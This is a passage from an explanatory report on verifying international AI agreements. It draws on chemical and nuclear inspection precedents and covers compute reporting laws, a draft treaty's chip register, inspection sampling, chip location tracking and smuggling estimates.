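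Samples soon cast doubt on the rest of Syria's declaration. According to Al-Bab (2020), Syria first declared four chemical warfare agents and added a fifth after talks with the OPCW. Almost three years into the process, the OPCW reported that its samples contained four agents whose presence Syria had not adequately explained. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) reports that Bashar al-Assad's government amended its declaration 20 times. States with poor records need to be able to correct honest mistakes, but allowing amendments also lets a dishonest state admit only what inspectors have already found.

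The OPCW knew for a decade that Syria's declaration was unreliable but could not get Syria to correct it. In 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote. The Assad government still had not resolved the problems when it fell in December 2024. Its successors let inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that, besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the organisation had information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type that struck Ghouta. Nineteen of the 26 problems that the OPCW had raised since 2014 were still unresolved.

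In June 2026 Syria's new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to the country's declaration, its foreign minister said in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that August. As in North Korea, samples had shown inspectors early on that the declaration was wrong, but the old government denied them the access they needed to find what was missing.

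### How much a few cases can show

These cases show that laboratory analysis can disprove a specific false claim, and that a state can pass inspections at its declared sites while building a weapon nearby. They do not show how often declarations catch cheating, because a state that hid its work successfully would not appear in the historical record. Iraq's programme came to light because Iraq lost a war, and many of Syria's weapons came to light because its government fell.

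Baker acknowledges this problem but gives two reasons to think there are few such secrets. Nuclear weapons bring deterrence and prestige mainly when others know about them, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason may be weaker for AI, because a state could benefit from a forbidden model while keeping it secret.

The strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has no known major failure, but this record is hard to interpret because the systems may have faced few serious attempts to cheat. Baker calls the Additional Protocol nearly untested against secret weapons work. States choose whether to accept it, and one that plans to cheat has a reason to refuse. The protocol's main test came in Iran, where inspectors took samples at three suspected sites and found traces of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain.

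Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 agreements from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties almost always inspect each other. Treaties with many members rely on an international body about half the time, since hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate. The data cover what the treaties provided for, but not whether it worked. The researchers also observe that states have tended not to request formal challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. They therefore propose that, for AI, unusual patterns of computation should trigger inspections automatically.

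### From plutonium and missiles to chips

Baker is cautiously optimistic about agreements on large-scale AI training, concluding that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has already overcome. For example, Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as the nuclear inspections states already accept, or less.

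The necessary preparations are substantial. Researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing company secrets. Governments would have to set up a limited system early, with powers they could extend quickly. Baker bases the second recommendation on the IAEA's experience after Iraq. The agency could adopt some new techniques by majority vote, but wider inspection rights needed ratification in each country and took years longer.

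Baker takes the difficulties one at a time and finds a nuclear verification system that coped with each. That doesn't prove that one verification system for AI could cope with all of them together, or that governments would want it enough to pay for it. Negotiators agreed on nuclear verification after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, whereas some of the dangers of AI were still speculative when Baker wrote in 2023.

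The comparison works best for declarations of hardware. An inspector can count chips and read their serial numbers much as START inspectors counted missiles. Chips have an advantage over uranium, because production of the most advanced ones is far more concentrated. But a missile count was enough to show whether the declared arsenal was within the START limits, while a chip count can confirm compliance only with a rule about how many chips someone owns. Most rules on AI would concern use, which makes chips more like chlorine. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, but a cluster of AI chips can train medical models as well as cyberweapons. They add that inspection rules would need constant revision because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons, and that inspectors paid $80,000 to $130,000 a year could earn several times as much in the industry they were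 inspecting.

Nuclear history offers much less help with declarations of use. Inspectors caught North Korea's false account in 1992 because waste from past reprocessing still existed and they could trace its origin from its isotopes. A computation leaves no comparable residue, so an inspector could not tell from a physical sample that a chip now serving a chatbot had earlier trained a forbidden model. Baker lists environmental sampling among the methods with no obvious equivalent in AI, and notes that nuclear inspectors never had to work out what a computer had been used for.

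Someone would have to record the evidence while the chips were working, for instance in a tamper-evident log built into the chip. Inspectors could check a declaration against such a log, as they did with the waste in North Korea, but the log would sit inside hardware that the declaring party controls. North Korea could hide its waste but could not change the isotopic evidence once inspectors had a sample.

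## Declarations of AI chips and training in laws and draft treaties

Governments have so far required declarations about AI from companies. Only draft treaties would require states to make them to each other. The United States had a federal reporting requirement from October 2023 to January 2025, the European Union has one now, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These requirements mostly cover models and the training runs that produce them, while the most detailed draft treaty starts with declarations of chips. This difference largely determines whether anyone could notice a missing declaration.

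### The US reporting order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect two kinds of report. Companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models, or intended to, had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. This requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This covered clusters in a single data centre with a fast internal network and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second.

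An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the cluster threshold corresponded to roughly 100,000 of them. The order did not specify the precision, however, and at 8 bits the chip is about twice as fast, so about 50,000 would have been enough. The invented data centre, with its 10,000 chips, was far too small to count as a reportable cluster, so its operator would have had to report only if it planned a training run above 10^26 operations.

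In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent procedure in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would email the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, the bureau could demand a new version within 14 days. The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which also lets the president inspect premises and records and take sworn testimony, but the proposed procedure consisted only of questions and answers.

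The procedure would have done little to reveal missing reports. A company that had once reported a run or cluster would have had to confirm, in each of the next seven quarters, that it had nothing new to report, but a company that had never reported would not have had to confirm anything. The bureau therefore could not have told from a developer's silence whether it had no qualifying run or was hiding one.

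The rule also would not have banned any training. The bureau wanted the information mainly to judge whether the defence industry could get safe and reliable models. Because a truthful report would not have exposed a violation, even a long record of honest filings would have been weak evidence of whether parties would report honestly when the truth would incriminate them.

Such a record never built up. The bureau sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. It later estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that the threshold for models was higher than the computation used to train all or virtually all models then in use. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as unfinished in November 2024. President Trump rescinded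 the underlying order on 20 January 2025, so quarterly filing probably never began. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the order as proof that governments can administer such reporting, though not that the reports would be accurate or complete. One survey and an unfinished rule seem to be weak evidence even that governments can administer it.

The current federal approach is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine certain models before sharing them with other trusted partners. A model's ability to carry out cyber operations determines whether the order covers it. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

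### Model thresholds in Europe and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US figure. The company that provides the model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, and it can request documents or evaluate a model itself. A company that owns thousands of chips but provides no such model does not have to notify the Commission.

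A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold that once covered only the largest models soon covers many ordinary ones. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act contains no formula for adjusting it automatically.

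New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as the rescinded federal order. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the total includes fine-tuning and other substantial changes the developer makes after the original training. Only large developers must register, meaning those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must register by 1 January 2027 with DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the state has already opened a registration portal. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that they must renew a statement of compliance at least every two years and whenever ownership changes. They must also send the office a quarterly summary of their catastrophic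 risk assessments. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Because of the revenue test, a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model using more than 10^26 operations without registering. It would still have to publish a basic report when it deployed the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Illinois will require independent audits under a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027. Such checks can show whether a company has a serious safety plan and follows it. But neither the National Law Review nor The Paypers describes any independent check on the amount of training computation, which determines whether the New York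 law applies.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent technical way to confirm them or to find training runs that developers left out. A developer could try to stay below a threshold by splitting a project into smaller runs or by training a new model on the outputs of an older one. What counts as a single training run, or as training at all, is also open to dispute.

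Outsiders can see few of the filings, so it is hard for them to judge how well these reporting rules work. US law treats the answers to the 2024 survey as confidential. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes the safety reports that New York will receive as confidential too. The legal texts specify who must report what, the deadlines and the fines, but they don't show how many developers have reported or whether the numbers were right. Even a published list of filings would not show which developers had failed to file.

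### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have not agreed to declare chips or training runs to each other, as far as public accounts of their talks show. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, shortly before the two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

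Such a channel could one day carry declarations, but for now each government would use it only after something went wrong. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### A draft treaty that starts from chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025, proposes much stricter rules than any of these laws. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of New York's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It, sets out these ideas as treaty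 articles with commentary. Its authors offer it as an illustration, noting that they are not policymakers or experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

The annotated treaty would require states to declare both training and chips. Before a training run in the middle range, a state would send a new agency, the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), all the training code and an estimate of the operations required, and would give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The state could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, unless the agency had said it needed longer.

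The chip declaration applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more combined computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a sufficiently fast network, or work together on the same jobs. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify, as would every supercomputer.

Under Article V, each state would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and give the agency a register. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections to each other, along with their serial numbers where available. The state would update it at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks in advance so that the agency could observe it. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction, to prevent a state from reporting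 working chips as broken and running them elsewhere.

Chips could be brought together without governments seizing them. In its commentary on Article V, If Anyone Builds It explains that large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Article VII deals with what the chips are doing. It provides for continuous checks on site and lists six possible methods:

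- inspectors
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- mechanisms on the chips themselves
- operators' declarations of their workloads
- re-running declared workloads at a facility of the agency

A declaration of use is thus one of several options, and the agency would decide which to use. If the available methods could not give it enough assurance that a set of chips was free of prohibited work, Article VII would require the operator to switch those chips off. This would give operators a strong reason to make their declarations checkable. In New York, by contrast, a developer can carry on as before even if nobody can confirm its figure.

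Given the draft's numbers, the checks would have to be continuous. *If Anyone Builds It* calculates that 16 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At the same speed per chip, the 10,000 chips in the invented data centre would reach 10^24 in about 28 hours, so an inspector who came once a month would probably miss it.

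### What the drafters expect it to cost

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its plan needs unprecedented international cooperation, restrictions on how people use AI chips, and limits on scientific research, and that the political will for it does not exist. It argues that these measures are proportionate because premature superintelligence could kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify them. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or that regulation could manage it, has much less reason to support the same verification.

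They explain why they reject less demanding versions. If states handed over chips voluntarily, some would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume the other was holding some back. If the agreement covered only newly made chips, a state might train a dangerous model on existing ones.

The researchers propose the research ban, which they admit is controversial, partly because of the chip threshold. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a threshold of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and about two after the second to give the same protection. Inspectors would soon have to look for consumer computers. The researchers would rather stop the research that drives this trend, although doing so would obviously hold back science.

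Their plan lets existing chips keep running approved models, which preserves much of the chips' economic value. But a state that openly abandoned the agreement would already have the hardware to start training. A harsher plan that destroyed the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a state by a decade or more.

A note to Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It* says that inspectors should see only what they need, without access to military secrets or users' data, but leaves open how to achieve this. The commentary on Article V presents physically consolidating chips as a response to the weak security of current chips. It uses an estimate that developing on-chip mechanisms that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years. Producing or retrofitting chips would take more time, after which monitors might be able to check them wherever they were.

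### What a chip register adds

The table compares the four instruments and applies each to the invented data centre, assuming its chips are H100s that serve a chatbot.

| Instrument | Who declares, and to whom | Threshold | The invented data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Developers and cluster owners, to the US Commerce Department | Training above 10^26 operations; clusters with a peak of 10^20 operations per second | Too small to report as a cluster |
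| EU AI Act | Model providers, to the European Commission | Training above 10^25 operations | No declaration of chips; the chatbot's provider may have to notify the model |
| RAISE Act | Large developers, to New York's DIGIT office | Training above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | No declaration of chips; the chatbot's developer may have to register |
| Annotated draft treaty | States, to the ISIA | Clusters larger than 16 H100s; training above 10^22 operations | Every chip goes on the register |

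Suppose the company secretly trained a large model there last spring. A regulator that asks only about models would receive no filing and would have no other record to show that one was missing. Under the draft treaty, the company would have to account for 10,000 known chips, so it could hide the run only by lying about what those chips did or by using unregistered ones.

Verifiers can also compare a register with other lists. Under the draft, the agency would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and governments could use distributors' sales records to trace older ones. Nobody keeps a comparable list of training runs, because a run has no sales record or serial number.

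Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters as well as models, but only on very large clusters. Its threshold was about 6,000 times higher than the draft treaty's, so a developer could have owned several large data centres without having to report any of them. The treaty's threshold of 16 chips closes that gap, but clusters that small are much harder to find. If Anyone Builds It predicts that data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and that those with 10,000 would probably be fairly easy. It describes the difficulty as uncertain at 1,000 chips and says the search might become quite difficult below 100.

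At the speeds in the commentary, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the prohibited 10^24 operations in 12 days, and 100 would need about four months. The draft therefore bans training runs that could take place on clusters so small that its drafters aren't sure anyone could find them. They suggest an alternative in which states would declare the largest data centres first, then smaller ones as intelligence services got better at searching. But they admit that this would give a dishonest state more time to hide its chips.

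For small clusters, the drafters rely mainly on each country's own authorities, who can demand records, interview technicians and send in the police. That works when a company is hiding chips from its government, but a government that is hiding chips would be in charge of the search for them, which the commentary recognises as a significant challenge. Article X of If Anyone Builds It's draft offers protection and asylum to whistleblowers. It also lets the agency inspect a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country, if a majority of its 15-member council agrees. The suspected state would still have to approve the inspectors.

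## Checking declared chips against records and inspections

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical data centre enters its 10,000 chips in a register like the one in the draft treaty, with a serial number and an address for each. A verifier can test whether the register is correct by looking for the chips it lists. To test whether it is complete, the verifier has to check other evidence, such as a factory's production records, for chips missing from the register.

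| Evidence | How the check works | What it mainly tests | How a cheater might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection and serial numbers | Inspectors look for a sample of the listed chips | Correctness | Copied labels, dummy servers |
| Location attestation | A chip answers a timed signal | Correctness | Stealing the chip's secret key |
| Production and sales records | The verifier compares chips made and sold with chips declared | Completeness | Secret factories, shell companies |
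| Customs records | The verifier compares imports with the needs of declared sites | Completeness | Smuggling, false paperwork |
| Satellite images | Analysts look for large sites missing from the register | Completeness | Building underground or under water |
| Power supply | The verifier compares a site's electricity use with its declared chips | Both, roughly | Placing the site inside a power plant |

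Power appears under both headings because a site that draws too little electricity for its declared chips may not have them all, and a site that draws too much may have undeclared chips.

### Inspecting a random sample

A register of chip owners and locations needs no new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates it highly feasible within a year. Inspectors would visit declared data centres and check that a random sample of the listed chips is there. Between visits, cameras and controls at the doors would show whether anyone had carried chips out. The main difficulty is political, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

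The formula that Cankaya and colleagues use for hashed records also applies to chips. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, *k* random checks find at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 100 chips were missing from the invented data centre (*f* = 1%), inspectors who looked for 300 listed chips at random (*k* = 300) would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

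In a national register of a million chips, the same 300 checks would be just as likely to find a gap if 1% were missing, but that 1% would be 10,000 chips, enough to fill the invented data centre. On the draft treaty's assumptions, even 1,000 chips could complete a banned training run in 12 days. If 1,000 of the million were missing, *f* would be 0.1%, and 300 checks would have only a 26% chance of finding a gap. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to bring the chance back to 95%.

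Honestly kept registers also contain mistakes. If 0.5% of the entries are wrong for innocent reasons, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one error. Baker and colleagues warn that it may be hard to tell small violations from statistical noise with methods based on sampling. A single mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions, and the verifier has to judge whether there are more mismatches than clerical error would explain.

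The formula also assumes that an inspector always recognises a missing chip, but recent smuggling cases suggest that inspectors can be fooled. In a case against employees of the server maker Super Micro, US prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy researcher Gregory Allen cited a report by The Information that smugglers who received notice of an inspection had copied serial numbers from servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

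If a check exposes a missing chip only with probability *q*, the chance of finding a gap falls to 1 − (1 − *fq*)^*k*. If fakes fooled inspectors nine times out of ten, the 300 checks that had a 95% chance of success would have a 26% chance. Improving the checks would help more than adding to them. Baker and colleagues suggest unique identifiers that are hard to fake. Some chips, including the H100, already contain a secret cryptographic key, which could prove a chip's identity better than a label does, provided nobody had extracted the key.

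Inspectors also need to be independent of the seller. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they use them and to accept in-person inspections. GZERO Media reports that the inspectors are often local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an incentive to sell, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

Even perfect inspections of this kind could not find another 3,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse, because inspectors pick only chips that are on the register. They might notice undeclared racks in a building they visit. Baker and colleagues propose checking a data centre's design for secret rooms, including during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. This would make undeclared racks harder to hide in the data centre, but it would not reveal the warehouse.

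### Timed signals

Inspectors cannot visit every chip often, so several proposals would have chips confirm their locations remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message left, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A dishonest owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Using several servers narrows the area further.

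IAPS's think-tank paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this method as harder to fool than GPS and much less precise, but still precise enough to enforce export controls. It can help show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China. It would be far less useful for showing that a company had moved chips from its declared data centre to a warehouse across town, or that a government was hiding chips within its own borders.

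Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can defeat this check by putting the key in another device at the declared address. That device will respond on time while the real chip is used elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that existing chips are probably not secure enough against the most capable states, and that better ones would take at least two years. A separate secure processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Technicians would need access to each chip to install the processor, so this would not help with chips whose location is unknown.

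*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that timed signals backed by physical inspections are the most feasible combination. It says they would probably give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible but non-trivial cost. It also warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. The report recommends that one body keep a record of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Without that record, a regulator could learn that a chip was in Singapore but not whether it was supposed to be there.

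The United States may soon require such checks for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

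The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and listed several acceptable mechanisms, including "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal experience, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this wording does not require random or short-notice visits. An owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived.

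The industry has questioned whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland reports that Nvidia announced at the end of November that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install Fleet Intelligence, a program that can show US government auditors where the chips are.

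The bill covers exported chips, and Nvidia's requirement covers customers abroad. An agreement between the United States and China would also have to cover chips installed in the United States.

### Starting from the factory

Sampling can test whether a declaration is complete if the verifier draws the sample from a list that the declaring party didn't make. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. A verifier could pick 300 serial numbers from a factory's production records and ask where each chip is now. If 1% of the chips on that list had been moved to undeclared sites, the verifier would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. The test would miss chips from a secret factory, because they would not be on the list.

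According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and production also depends on scarce equipment such as the lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Secret production at scale would therefore be difficult for some years.

Outsiders can already estimate the total output of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, calculates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs, with as much computing power as two million H100s. It also uses customs records to estimate how much AI computing power each country has imported. A country that declared far less than this estimate would have to explain the difference.

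Customs records can also contradict each other. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Comparing the records requires no access to data centres, but it can't show where the servers went. Differences in how the two countries record trade could also explain part of the gap.

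Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for a sudden rise in a region's imports of AI chips beyond what its declared facilities need. They note that a state could avoid such a rise by making its own chips or using older ones.

### Smuggled chips and old chips

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how many chips can escape the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. H100-equivalents measure computing power, not the number of chips. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reports alone point to nearly 300,000.

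SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. In *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, Tom's Hardware calculates that this could mean 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or 2.1 million if all were the older H200s. Both numbers are above Epoch's range, but SemiAnalysis has not disclosed a chip count, and its estimate may include 2026 shipments.

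Public documents reveal much less. The non-profit C4ADS searched them and identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, along with 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing purchases with diversions. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers, but they allege that at least $510 million worth was diverted.

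The width of Epoch's range matters more to a verifier than its midpoint. Epoch's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Adding the range to that means the total could be between 1.5 and 2.8 million. A Chinese declaration of 1.9 million would match the median estimate but could still leave out 900,000, which is 90 times the capacity of the invented data centre.

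Smugglers hid these chips from the United States, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are and could declare them. Their owners might hesitate to come forward if that exposed them or their suppliers to punishment. An agreement could offer an amnesty, though that would reward people who had evaded export controls.

Chips bought legally before any register existed cause a similar problem. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, there was no known central record of the millions already in use. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. They think verifiers could perhaps work out retrospectively who owns many existing chips and where they are. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes that governments use distributors' sales records, among other tools, to trace them. Resales would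 leave gaps, as would owners who said their missing chips had broken.

Old chips' share of total computing power would fall quickly if sales kept growing. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. At that pace, and if nobody retired any chips, a register of only new chips would cover 60% of all AI computing power after one year and 84% after two. But the amount of unregistered computing power would stay the same, and a developer could still use it to train a forbidden model.

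### Small sites and small owners

Satellites and power records work best on large sites. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the 10,000 chips in the hypothetical data centre can draw 7 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. At that rate, 100 chips draw 70 kilowatts, and the 16 chips at the draft treaty's threshold draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger.

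Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising because computing equipment gives off heat that is hard to mask. They also suggest estimating a site's computation from its electricity supply, noting that economists have used electricity data in a similar way to question China's growth figures. A state could hide a site by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water or placing the chips inside a power plant. Because these methods can defeat satellite images, Baker and colleagues treat the images as a supplement. But hiding a site creates other risks for the cheater. Few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, for example, and employees of any company that takes the job might reveal the site.

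A cheater could also divide the chips among ordinary-looking buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which probably contain no AI chips, and better methods of distributed training let separate sites train a model together. For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A sales record for 5,000 chips is equally useful whether the buyer puts them in one building or fifty.

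Owners of chips below the threshold have nothing to declare. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the threshold would have affected very few private individuals. Its draft asks states only for "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of chips above one H100-equivalent and to notice when someone assembles a new cluster. *If Anyone Builds It* does not expect many unregistered chips to remain after states have registered all the clusters, and it relies partly on whistleblowers to report new clusters.

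That expectation could fail if owners divided their chips to avoid registration. A hundred owners with 15 H100s each would have 1,500 chips in total without having to register any. If they connected the chips over a fast enough network, they could perform the 10^24 operations that the draft prohibits in about eight days. The draft would count the connected chips as one cluster, but none of them would appear in the register. Requiring sellers to record every sale to such owners would help, and the drafters mention this as a stricter option.

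### Declared locations as military targets

A register of chips also shows where they are, which a hostile state could use to choose targets. Baker and colleagues cite the precedent of the United States and the Soviet Union, which exchanged the locations of their nuclear bases, and point to deterrence and physical shielding as ways to reduce the danger.

The precedent shows that rivals will sometimes accept such a list, but a superpower that lost its missile bases could still retaliate from submarines at sea, whose positions the two sides did not exchange. A state that had moved all its AI chips into declared data centres would have no hidden reserve. *If Anyone Builds It* counts this as an advantage, because other parties could more easily destroy the chips if the state persisted in violating the treaty. A government that feared false accusations would see it as a reason to refuse such a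 list.

A register would tell an attacker little new about the largest sites, which are hard to hide and many of which appear in news reports. It would disclose more about small or military sites. Harack and colleagues propose a cryptographic escrow that would let a state keep entries sealed until a verifier selected them, and timed signals may reveal only a chip's general location. But inspectors have to know where a site is to visit it.

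### What a verified count leaves open

Suppose inspectors find all 10,000 chips at the invented data centre, and sales records show that the company bought no others. The verifier then knows the most computation the company could have done, but not what it used the chips for. The serial numbers and sales records would be the same whether the company had run its chatbot all year or had spent two days on a forbidden training run. Electricity readings could confirm that the chips were busy, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that power alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling.

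## Why honest workloads are hard to classify

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could use data they largely already have to determine a workload's type and how much computation it used, without reading the customer's code. Harack and colleagues draw on that paper for their much more pessimistic view that workloads are hard to classify even when operators are honest.

The paper can support both views because its favourable conclusion is narrow. Heim and colleagues call classification "likely feasible" for large-scale training and inference, and they want the cloud company to investigate further when a result is uncertain. A treaty verifier would also have to deal with smaller workloads and with data centres that AI developers own. Heim and colleagues warn that in such data centres the developer and the record keeper are essentially the same company, so there is no independent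 check.

### What cloud companies can see

Heim and colleagues divide AI work into design (experiments with new models), training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning) and deployment. These stages differ in scale, so a cloud company could examine only the small fraction of its customers with enough chips to train a frontier model. Within that group, the researchers expected a large training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication between chips and little internet traffic, and they expected utilisation to vary more during inference.

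These were expectations rather than measurements. The paper has more direct evidence about what cloud companies record. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, the researchers learned that large and small companies often already collect this kind of data to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. Six interviews are a small sample. An important exception is the "bare-metal" customer, who rents a whole server and runs all the software on it. This makes it difficult for the cloud company to read the chips' utilisation, although the company still controls the network.

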